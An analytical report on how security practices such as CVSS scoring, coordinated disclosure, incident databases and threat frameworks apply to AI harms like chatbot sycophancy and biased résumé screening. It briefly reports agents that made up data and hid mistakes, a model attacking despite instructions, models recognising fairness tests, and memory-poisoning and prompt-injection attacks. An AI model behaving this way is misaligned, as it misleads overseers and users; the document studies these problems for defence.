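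A third audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found almost no bias. It sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only names. Each model rated applications on a five-point scale, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates side by side. The audit planned 36 comparisons across the three domains, four groups and three formats. About two of these would look significant at the 5 percent level even if no bias existed, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Black names got slightly higher ratings in hiring, by about 0.05 points. In the rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about twice as much as the largest demographic effect, though the data couldn't establish that the two effects really differed.

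*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. According to Keita and colleagues' review, the gaps appeared when the prompt included realistic context about the job, and simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent them.

These audits used different models, prompts, cues and decisions, so nobody can say which difference explains their disagreement. An audit of a model's yes-or-no answers is weak evidence about its salary estimates, and an audit of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. An employer therefore has to test the model and prompt it actually uses, on the decision it uses them for.

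### When the audit itself goes wrong

A null result doesn't prove that a model is fair, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that software is secure, but an auditor can state how small a bias the test would have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by planting artificial disparities in their triage rankings, much as a security team stages a break-in to test its alarms. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but couldn't distinguish the smaller estimate from zero. After collecting more data, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 rank positions against Black candidates in the hiring rankings. In lending and triage, a penalty more than twice that size could have gone undetected.

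They also nearly reported a bias that wasn't there. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring tests, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But the random selection had given the groups of names different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

Models may also notice that someone is testing them. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the candidates' names, with ties allowed. The models tied the candidates every time. When asked afterward, in an open question, what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The ties don't show that the models were hiding their preferences, because a tie is a sensible answer to identical applications, and the models also tied every set that differed only in a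 hobby or neighborhood. But the ties also give no information about how the models rank candidates whose applications differ in quality. When the researchers spread the names across applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2 percent of the time, so all the ranking results come from those sets.

Names also reveal little about who someone is. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues compared how language models responded to texts in African American English and to texts with the same meaning in standard English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) recounts that the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s, yet their associations were fairly positive when the prompt named the race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast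 was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 newer models. All 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable, 14 of them significantly so, and all 19 rated the writers' tone as significantly less professional. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a larger bias when models compared the two versions directly, the same format in which Vohra and Ravikiran detected no penalty for names. Few people write a résumé in dialect, so these results matter more for screening by chat or interview transcript. But they show that a model can pass an audit based on names and still penalize some of the same people.

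A matched-pair audit also misses bias that comes from other details in the résumé. A screener that marks down career breaks will treat Emily and Greg identically if their résumés are otherwise identical. Among real applicants, it may reject more women because more women have taken breaks. The employer needs the results for real applicants to detect this. Whether it is unfair depends on which of several conflicting fairness criteria the employer has adopted.

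### Logs and incident response

Security logs help an investigator reconstruct one event. A team looking for group bias needs a record of every decision, including the unremarkable ones, along with the version of the model and prompt that produced it. The team also has to link the decisions to applicants' race, sex or age. The screener shouldn't see that information, and the employer may never have collected it.

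American employers may soon have fewer legal reasons to keep such records. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was interpreting the law on disparate impact, which is liability for a neutral policy that falls harder on one group, unconstitutionally. The opinion covers the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. The EEOC planned to rescind those guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the agency also wants to drop the related recordkeeping requirements. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Experts quoted by Maurer (2026) in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* still advise employers to analyze their results for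 adverse impact. Applicants can also still sue. Gao and colleagues note that in June a federal judge ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

Records of individual decisions do little good unless someone totals them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a voice recognition system that the testing organization ETS used to catch people who sat English tests for others. Immigrants to Britain had to pass a test of this kind. Over three years the system flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a flagged test invalid. Reviewing the recordings case by case, they declared more than half invalid, and the British government canceled visas and began deportations. Any single flag looked plausible, but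 a simple count would have shown that something was badly wrong, just as a count can reveal a gap between groups.

Responding to a biased screener also differs from responding to an intrusion. After an intrusion, a security team closes the hole, reads the log to see what the attacker touched, and informs the people affected. An employer that discovers a biased screener can switch it off, but it has no single break-in to put a date on and no list of victims. It could give every rejected applicant in the disfavored group a second look. If it kept the original applications, it could also run them through the screener again under different names. In the example with 10 percent discordant pairs, about seven or eight of the 55 rejected applicants would pass under a name from the other group, and the employer could contact them first. Rerunning applications works only if the bias depends on something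 the employer can swap, so it would help with bias based on names but not with bias based on career breaks.

### What incident databases can reveal

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They drew the incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, whose editors review each entry, and coded by hand what had gone wrong and who had been harmed. An incident could have several causes. The most common was malicious use, in 198 cases (40 percent), much of it involving deepfakes for scams, political disinformation and nonconsensual pornography. Poor training data, a category that includes data reflecting social biases, was a cause in only 25 cases.

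Velázquez and colleagues earlier analyzed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most harm was not malicious and that the person harmed was usually the user. In the newer study, most harm fell on people who hadn't used the system. Li and colleagues attribute both contrasts to a real difference between generative and older AI.

That is plausible, since a deepfake scam requires both a generator and a criminal who uses it. Other counts fit the explanation fairly well. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found malicious intent in only 8 of the first 92 entries in the AI Incident Database. MIT's incident tracker shows the share of intentional incidents rising every year from 2021 to 2025, during a surge in incidents involving generated images, video and voices. In Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents from the same database, covering all kinds of AI, most harm was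 still unintentional, and 89 cases involved errors, malfunctions or bias.

But the two larger studies also differed in method. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify incidents, whereas Li and colleagues classified them themselves and assumed the worst when a report left the outcome unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, Li and colleagues assumed the decision was wrong. Sorting incidents by intent also takes judgment, because negligence falls between accident and malice. We can't tell from the two totals alone how much of the contrast comes from the technology and how much from the way incidents were counted.

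Neither total can show whether most AI harm is malicious, because the databases record only some kinds of harm. The AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event, and Li and colleagues warn that harm that builds up over time is unlikely to be recorded. The entries come largely from journalism, and Li and colleagues also expect sensational subjects such as deepfakes to be overreported. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a third database, compiled automatically from news reports.

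The AI Incident Database is especially likely to leave out group bias. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to be a specific event or traceable episode. Studies that report a pattern without identifying individual cases go into a separate category of "issues", so none of the hiring audits above would count as an incident. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For each of the 55 rejected applicants, the answer is probably yes, because an unbiased screener would have rejected most of them too. The group has lost five places, but no single applicant can show that one of them was theirs. Discrimination does get into the database when someone documents a particular decision, which usually takes a reporter, a lawsuit or a regulator.

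Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show how dangerous a system is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a rising count can mean more reporting, more use or more harm per use. They tried to separate these causes for conversations in which American users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025. Using other sources, mainly OpenAI's figures, they estimated that such conversations had tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while the number with a harmful response had grown by a factor of about 1.7. The risk per conversation would have fallen by more than 40 percent. The estimates are rough, and their model gives only a 59 percent weight to the conclusion that use grew while the risk per conversation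 fell.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems for harms too diffuse or private to make the news. Companies rarely volunteer this data. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of them.

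## Severity scores, fixes and flaw reports

A company that learns of a problem in its AI system has to decide how urgent it is, how to fix it and whom to tell. Security teams have developed routines for this over about 30 years. A researcher who finds a vulnerability normally tells the vendor in private and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* describes how Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data and gave OpenAI the customary 90 days.

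The vulnerability may also get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, which the nonprofit MITRE manages, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The US National Vulnerability Database adds the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score. A hospital or a bank can then check whether it uses an affected product and how quickly it needs the patch.

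### How security teams score severity

The simplest score multiplies likelihood by impact. A threat with a 10 percent chance of costing $1 million this year has an expected cost of $100,000. It ranks above a threat with a 50 percent chance of costing $50,000, which has an expected cost of $25,000.

DREAD, an older Microsoft method, rates threats by damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a common version, the analyst scores each factor from 0 to 10 and averages the scores. Microsoft had dropped the method by about 2008 because analysts tended to disagree about the ratings.

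Analysts would disagree even more about a delusional spiral. Suppose two analysts both give it 9 for damage, 2 for reproducibility and 1 for affected users. Exploitability and discoverability measure how easily an attacker could use and find the weakness, but a spiral has no attacker. If one analyst enters 0 for both, the average is 2.4. The other might enter 10 for both, because anyone can start a flattering conversation without trying, and get 6.4.

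The standard today is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the basic formula for damage that stays within the vulnerable system is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, or 0 if the impact is 0

C, I and A stand for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high.

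An analyst might rate the attack on a chatbot's memory as doing low damage to integrity, since the attacker changes only one entry, and no other damage. That gives an impact of 1.41. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 2.84. The four smaller numbers mean that the attack works over the internet, needs no special conditions, needs no account, and requires the victim to click something. The total is 4.3, a "medium" score.

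The conversations that preceded the mania of Østergaard's patient didn't leak data, alter it or take ChatGPT offline, so their impact and score are both 0, however easily such a conversation can happen. The biased résumé screener also gets 0. An analyst could count the patient's beliefs as data and rate the damage to their integrity as low, but with the same exploitability the conversations would score only 4.3, the same as a planted preference for a website. CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, has a more complicated formula and an optional label for physical safety, but its base score still depends on the same three kinds of damage.

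CVSS rates the severity of technical weaknesses for people who run software, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that a conversation was harmless. The score is misleading when a company ranks every problem in one queue by CVSS, because sycophancy would then always come last.

### A small rate and a large number

Likelihood is also hard to estimate. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

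Seven users in 10,000 is about 560,000 people a week if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive had recently given that figure, as Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, points out. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The update gives no new rate, but if the old rate still held, the count would be about 630,000.

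Many of these people would have had symptoms without ChatGPT, and OpenAI counted signs in conversations, not diagnoses. The same person may show signs for many weeks, so multiplying the weekly count by 52 wouldn't give an annual total.

The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. It amounts to 700 people per million users. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 would be false alarms. The detector could also miss people whose delusions sound plausible. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

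To calculate likelihood times impact for delusional spirals, a team would also need to know how often ChatGPT makes these users worse. OpenAI's estimate doesn't include this, so the team would have to guess the most important number in the calculation. A guess of 1 percent would mean 5,600 people affected a week, and a guess of 0.01 percent would mean 56.

### Microsoft's rule

Microsoft proposes a different approach in its 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*. It warns that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood can be falsely reassuring, since something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. Microsoft recommends using impact to set a risk's priority and likelihood to choose the type of response. Rare but severe failures may go to human reviewers, while frequent ones need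 automated controls.

Multiplying the rate by the number of interactions gives the right count, so a team goes wrong only if it stops at the rate. But Microsoft's rule has a practical advantage when nobody knows the rate. A psychotic episode is severe, so a team can give delusional spirals a high priority without first working out whether they affect 56 people a week or 5,600.

The second half of the rule works less well here. As a share of users, 0.07 percent is rare, which points to human review. But OpenAI would need about 2,300 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of the 560,000 users. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Teams should choose the response by the number of cases, and for a product this large even a rare failure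 may need automated controls.

Frequent, mild harm is harder to prioritize. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, for example, a flattering chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did. An impact-first rule would put this harm after every severe risk, and a large AI company always has some. Multiplying likelihood by impact would work better, because it would at least account for how many people might be slightly worse off.

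The harm may also build up. One flattering reply does almost no harm, but a year of them might end a friendship. The impact rating therefore depends on whether the team rates a reply, a conversation or a year of use, and Microsoft doesn't specify which in its rule.

Rating impact twice, once for a person after long use and once for society as a whole, would be a sensible change. Longpre and colleagues separated individual from societal severity in FLARE-AI, the shared reporting system, after academic researchers told them that sycophancy might look minor for each person but become severe at scale. The sample report in their paper still has only one severity rating. Two ratings make mild, widespread harm visible, but a team still has to decide whether to deal with it before a severe harm that affects far fewer people.

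### Repairs without an agreed fixed state

A software patch typically changes a few lines of code, and developers can rerun the exploit to check whether the patch worked. No line of code makes a chatbot flatter people, so developers usually change its behavior by retraining it or rewriting its instructions. Both can also affect conversations that were fine before. OpenAI meant its GPT-4o update to be an improvement, but had to roll it back.

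A fix can also overcorrect. In an example from OpenAI, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the updated model tells him that no aircraft can do that. This case is easy because the belief can't be true. But a chatbot that has learned to doubt stories of persecution might also doubt a woman whose former partner really is following her, because it can judge only by what users tell it.

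Changing a model's instructions is faster than changing its weights, but models don't always follow instructions. For example, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an instruction not to.

OpenAI retrained GPT-5 to respond better to signs of psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, and measured the result in several ways.

| How OpenAI measured the repair | Compared with | Drop in unwanted responses |
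|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 89% (from 73% of responses to 8%) |
| Estimate from real ChatGPT traffic | Previous GPT-5 | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 responses to difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |

All three results point to a real improvement, but they differ too much to show how large it was. The clinicians compared the new model with an older one, which may explain part of the difference. None of the measures shows that the problem is gone, as an exploit that no longer works would for a security flaw. OpenAI could say only that bad responses had become less common, and there is no agreed standard for how rare they must be for the problem to count as fixed.

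The clinicians didn't always agree on what a bad response was, either. Across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. These were difficult conversations, and clinicians would presumably agree more often about a chatbot that encouraged suicide. Still, for a sizable share of responses, whether OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem depended on which clinician reviewed them.

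The same difficulty arises with the résumé screener, because auditors who define fairness differently could disagree about whether the employer had fixed it.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure* warns that a fix in one version of a model may not carry over to the next, and recommends that developers keep the evidence from every accepted report and use it to retest their models periodically. Outsiders have trouble doing this because most people use AI models through a company's website, where they often can't tell which version they have. Once the company changes the model, they can't reproduce the original problem.

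### Disclosure for flaws that nobody exploits

The CVE program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Even some attacks on AI systems have been hard to fit into the program. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's AI malware detector, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University published a note about it, but the problem never got a CVE number. Sycophancy fits the definition much less well, because it can cause harm without anyone exploiting it.

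Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has different rules for disclosing security vulnerabilities and "behavioral flaws" such as sycophancy. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to cause harm, and a specific technical fix exists. Transluce tells the developer about these vulnerabilities before the public, and generally waits no more than 60 days to publish if the system is already in public use. For behavioral flaws, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer first.

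This makes sense because secrecy is mainly meant to keep attackers from using a vulnerability before the vendor has fixed it. If a flaw does harm without an attacker, publishing it gives attackers little help. Publishing may also help people choose a safer product, as Transluce points out. Someone who talks to a flattering chatbot every night would benefit from hearing about the problem right away, even if a fix is months off.

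*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure* proposed a reporting process for such problems in 2024. It would work roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes an extended model card, a document that states what the system is for, how well it should perform, and which known problems the developer doesn't plan to fix.
2. Someone who finds behavior that contradicts the card submits examples of inputs and outputs.
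3. The developer checks the examples and decides whether they show a flaw. It can reject a report that relies on a biased sample.
4. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data from the developer.
5. If the report succeeds, the system saves the examples and tests later versions against them.

The appeal matters because AI models are expected to make some mistakes. A developer learns little from one spam email that gets past its filter, but a simple method for getting any spam past it is worth reporting. Complaints about bias are harder to judge. Ten bad outputs might reflect a pattern, or the reporter might have picked them out from among thousands of good ones. Often only the developer has the data to tell which is true, and it has an interest in the answer.

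The process also partly solves the problem of the missing fixed state, because the card sets the standard. A malware detector's card, for example, could state that the detector wrongly flags no more than one safe file in 1,000. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so if it had served as the card, anyone could have reported the April 2025 version of GPT-4o for violating it. But the developer writes the card, so a company that sells an AI companion could describe constant affirmation as the product's purpose, and affirmation would then not count as a flaw.

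The proposal partly addresses this with a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for something its card doesn't mention, flaws in that use can be reported too. A developer therefore couldn't rule out complaints about personal advice by calling its chatbot an office tool. The clause doesn't set a threshold for common use, and it does little about the companion, whose flattery is part of the intended use.

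In 2025 a group of 34 authors called for broader changes. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize the main ones:

- Researchers would use a standard report that includes how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.
- Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules.
- Bounty programs, which pay people for finding security bugs, would also cover safety and trustworthiness.
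- A central office would pass each report on to every company affected, because a flaw in one model often occurs in similar ones.

The frequency figure would be particularly useful for sycophancy. A screenshot of one flattering answer proves little, but if a chatbot praises 80 of 100 bad business plans, the developer can measure whether the next version praises fewer.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build much of this. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems and found that they differ in which reports they accept, what information they collect and who is notified. Only three allow anonymous reports. Their forms range from 7 to 53 fields. The table shows some of the differences.

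| Where the report goes | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports? | Process for sharing with others affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through the bounty platform Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | Yes | No |
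| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 | Yes | Yes |

A ChatGPT user worried about flattery would more naturally use OpenAI's "Report Content" form, but it has no process for sharing reports or way to make them public. If a rival's chatbot flattered users in the same way, the rival wouldn't learn about it through this form.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw and sorts them with a few yes-or-no questions. Two of these cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, so a delusional spiral can be reported as a harmful incident without an attacker. A third identifies reports of child sexual abuse material, which FLARE-AI redirects to the proper authorities because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. After these questions, the form shows only the relevant fields, up to 30 in all, and suggests where to send the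 report. The reporter makes the final choice, and by default FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

Flaw reports could go to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, coordinate a response among the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers. This should work well for a security hole that affects many products. To get a CVE number, though, sycophancy would still have to meet the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability, and FLARE-AI's conversion to CVSS wouldn't change what CVSS measures. Incident databases and the developers themselves are more promising places to send such reports.

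FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026. Only a few organizations had agreed to receive its reports (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and the organizations they list include no patient group or mental health charity.

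Accepting every kind of report also creates work. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes AI-generated reports already overloading security teams. A team can dismiss a fake exploit by running it and seeing it fail, but has no such quick test for a claim that a chatbot is too flattering.

Some developers now publish problems they find themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, which is when an AI system's goals or actions diverge from human intentions and values (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Sycophancy could fit that definition. OpenAI disclosed six incidents at the same time, all involving agents that had done things such as making up data and hiding mistakes.

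### Whether a harmed user would file a report

Eugene Torres could have filled in six required fields without much trouble, but he had little reason to report the chatbot because he largely believed it during his spiral. People in this state who contact politicians or space agencies want to announce their discoveries, not complain about the chatbot.

In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails that were close to flaw reports but read like praise. Milder flattery gives people even less to complain about, since they tend to like it.

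People who recover from delusions can report what happened, and some want to. Users have described their delusions to journalists, for example in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, and others gave researchers their chat logs, which they could also attach to a flaw report. They would find it much harder to say which version of the model they had used or how to reproduce a conversation that lasted for weeks, and they couldn't know how often the same thing happened to others. The developer might also have replaced the model by the time they recovered.

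A relative or a doctor may notice the problem sooner, and anyone can use FLARE-AI. But relatives often can't see the chats, and a doctor has to protect the patient's privacy. A form with questions about changes in the person's sleep, work and relationships would suit these reporters better than one with a field for steps to reproduce the flaw.

A rejected job applicant, by contrast, can't see how the screener treated anyone else and may not know that the employer used one. Longpre and colleagues mention a proposal to combine many reports, which might reveal a pattern that no applicant could see alone. People who already suspect discrimination would be more likely to report, so the combined reports couldn't measure the bias, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look.

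Some people who say ChatGPT harmed them have gone to court instead. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but a court can order a company to hand over its records.

In the same update, OpenAI announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, who would get a notification if the user seemed to need support. This feature doesn't depend on the user recognizing the harm, but OpenAI would still have to detect the problem, and the user would have to choose a contact before a spiral turned them against the people they trusted.

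## What practitioner frameworks cover and leave out

A team that wants to catch flattery or group bias before release can choose from several published frameworks. Some catalog attacks on AI systems. Others extend threat modeling to harms that involve no attacker, and government guidance covers AI risk more generally.

A framework can list a harm without giving the team a way to detect it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the company had no test that would have revealed it in the new model. Another framework that listed sycophancy would probably have made little difference.

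### Catalogs of attacks

The nonprofit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of ways to attack AI systems. MITRE bases it on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems to test them.

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. It also describes many techniques for achieving these aims and grades each as feasible, demonstrated or realized. One technique is to plant entries in a chatbot's memory to affect later conversations. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons tried this, so a team that checked its chatbot against ATLAS should find the threat before release.

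The team would find less help with a delusional spiral. All 16 descriptions of tactics begin with "The adversary is". In the technique closest to sycophancy, an attacker uses prompts to make a chatbot's answers seem more trustworthy, for example by adjusting its language or inventing citations. Apart from the attacker, this fairly describes part of what happened to Torres. But a team guarding against it would search for planted prompts, and nothing in the accounts of his case suggests there were any.

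MITRE's ATLAS covers harm to people under *External Harms*, which includes damage to an organization, its users or the general public, but only where adversaries cause it by abusing their access to a system. Its *User Harm* entry refers to "individual victims of the attack". Its *Societal Harm* entry mentions vulnerable groups and gives the example of children who see vulgar content. A team that kept to these definitions would leave out applicants whom a biased screener turns down, because they are not victims of an attack.

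The same assumption carries over into the documents that teams write with ATLAS. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer, has a public threat model organized by ATLAS tactics. Each entry under *Impact (AML.TA0011)* has fields for the ATLAS technique, the attack vector, the affected components, the current defenses and the remaining risk. An engineer recording that the agent flatters its user would have to leave the attack vector blank or make one up.

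ATLAS is expanding from naming attacks to helping teams test for them. MITRE (2026) describes playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with scenarios such as prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. The supporting code lets a team swap in different models. With these, a team can read about an attack and then test whether it works on its own product, a step OpenAI lacked for sycophancy.

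MAESTRO, which the AI researcher Ken Huang introduced in 2025, focuses on AI agents. The analyst divides the system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data up to the other agents and services the system interacts with, and looks for threats in each. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article by the security firm Bishop Fox, applies this method to an agent that books the cheapest flights for a company's employees.

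Most of the threats involve an attacker, such as a vendor that hides instructions in the data it sends the agent, but the agent can also go wrong without one. It might fly John Smith to a San Jose outside the United States, or book next year's flights because they cost less. These are small failures of values, since the agent pursues a low price when the employee wants the right trip. Bishop Fox suggests fixed limits, such as a maximum of $250 per flight, and having the agent ask for details like the year whenever a request is ambiguous. This works for flights because there is a right flight to book. A similar limit on how much a chatbot agrees with users would be hard to write.

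MAESTRO is less helpful for the two test cases. Its list of threats includes manipulation of evaluation metrics, which resembles OpenAI's problem with thumbs-up votes, but there is no sign that anyone manipulated those votes. Bias appears only as a possible fault in AI agents that do security work, so an analyst checking a résumé screener would have to think of it unprompted.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit best known for its lists of web security risks, publishes similar lists for language models and for agents. It also has a guide to threat modeling for systems with several agents, which Bishop Fox recommends as further reading.

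ATLAS and MAESTRO can still be good security tools, but a manager who sees a completed ATLAS review might wrongly conclude that the team has checked for AI risks in general.

### Microsoft's two lists

As early as 2019, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues), a joint project between Microsoft and Harvard, listed 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, alongside six unintentional ones. In an unintentional failure, a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

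Two of the six fit the GPT-4o update well. One is reward hacking, in which a system behaves in unintended ways because its reward differs from what its designers wanted. The other is incomplete testing, in which nobody tested the system in the conditions where people would use it. The other four are side effects, changes in the environment, difficult inputs that nobody has tampered with, and ordinary corruption such as blurred images.

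Neither sycophancy nor bias has its own entry. Group bias also doesn't fit the definition very well, because no single rejection has to be "completely unsafe".

Kumar and colleagues also described the attacks in much more detail. For each one, they recorded which security property it compromises, how much the attacker needs to know, and whether the attacker breaks any access rule. In seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker breaks no access rule. For example, someone who slightly alters an X-ray image to fool a diagnostic model submits it as a legitimate user would. Microsoft's engineers therefore already knew that permitted steps could add up to harm, and they distinguished these seven attacks from normal use by the attacker's purpose. For all six unintentional failures, they listed only "safety of the system" as compromised.

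Later work developed the two halves separately. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) treated the 11 attacks as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of types of software weakness. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) added to the unintentional failures a system whose objectives don't adequately specify people's values. That comes closer to sycophancy, but a team would still have to work out which values its own objectives had missed. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) argued that threat modeling should cover harm a system could do to its users as well as threats to the system, and gave a discriminatory bail-setting algorithm as an example.

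Microsoft's 2026 guidance adopts much of this wider view. It begins with assets, which include user safety and user trust, and then describes three kinds of accidental misuse:

- Users overestimate the system's intelligence and treat its answers as expert judgment.
- They use it for something its designers didn't plan for, or assume that it has safeguards it lacks.
- They rely on wrong or incomplete answers, typically because the design makes errors hard to notice.

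Torres's case, which began with office tasks, has elements of all three patterns. An analyst who worked through them for a general-purpose chatbot would have a good chance of imagining someone like him.

The patterns mostly describe user errors, though, while sycophancy is a model behavior. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, warning users didn't fully protect them. A team that considered only user error might add a disclaimer without making the model less sycophantic.

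Microsoft also tells teams to set "never do" boundaries, which rule out certain actions whatever the benefit. A team could forbid a chatbot from recommending illegal drugs, and a tester could check whether it ever does. Sycophancy is much harder to forbid this way because most agreement is harmless.

On bias, Microsoft warns that models work less well in some languages, dialects and cultures, and that these gaps matter even when nobody intends harm. It lists bias detection as a method AI systems need but doesn't explain how to do it. An employer who wanted to run a matched-pair audit would have to look elsewhere for instructions, including how many applications the audit requires.

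### Question cards

PLOT4ai (Practical Library of Threats for Artificial Intelligence) is a deck of cards, each with a question, that teams discuss in workshops or work through online. According to OECD's *PLOT4AI*, an entry in a catalog of tools for trustworthy AI, the deck has more than 100 threats in eight domains. Only one domain is cybersecurity. The others include bias and discrimination, safety, and ethics and fundamental rights, so most of the threats don't require an attacker.

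*Auditing AI systems in practice* reproduces cards from an older set of 86. They are fairly useful for the résumé screener. One card reads, "Can the data be representative of the different groups/populations?" The advice below it is to measure accuracy separately for minority groups, not just overall, and to consider rebalancing the training data. The card also includes a warning that correcting one kind of unfairness can create another. This happened in Amsterdam when the city reweighted its welfare data.

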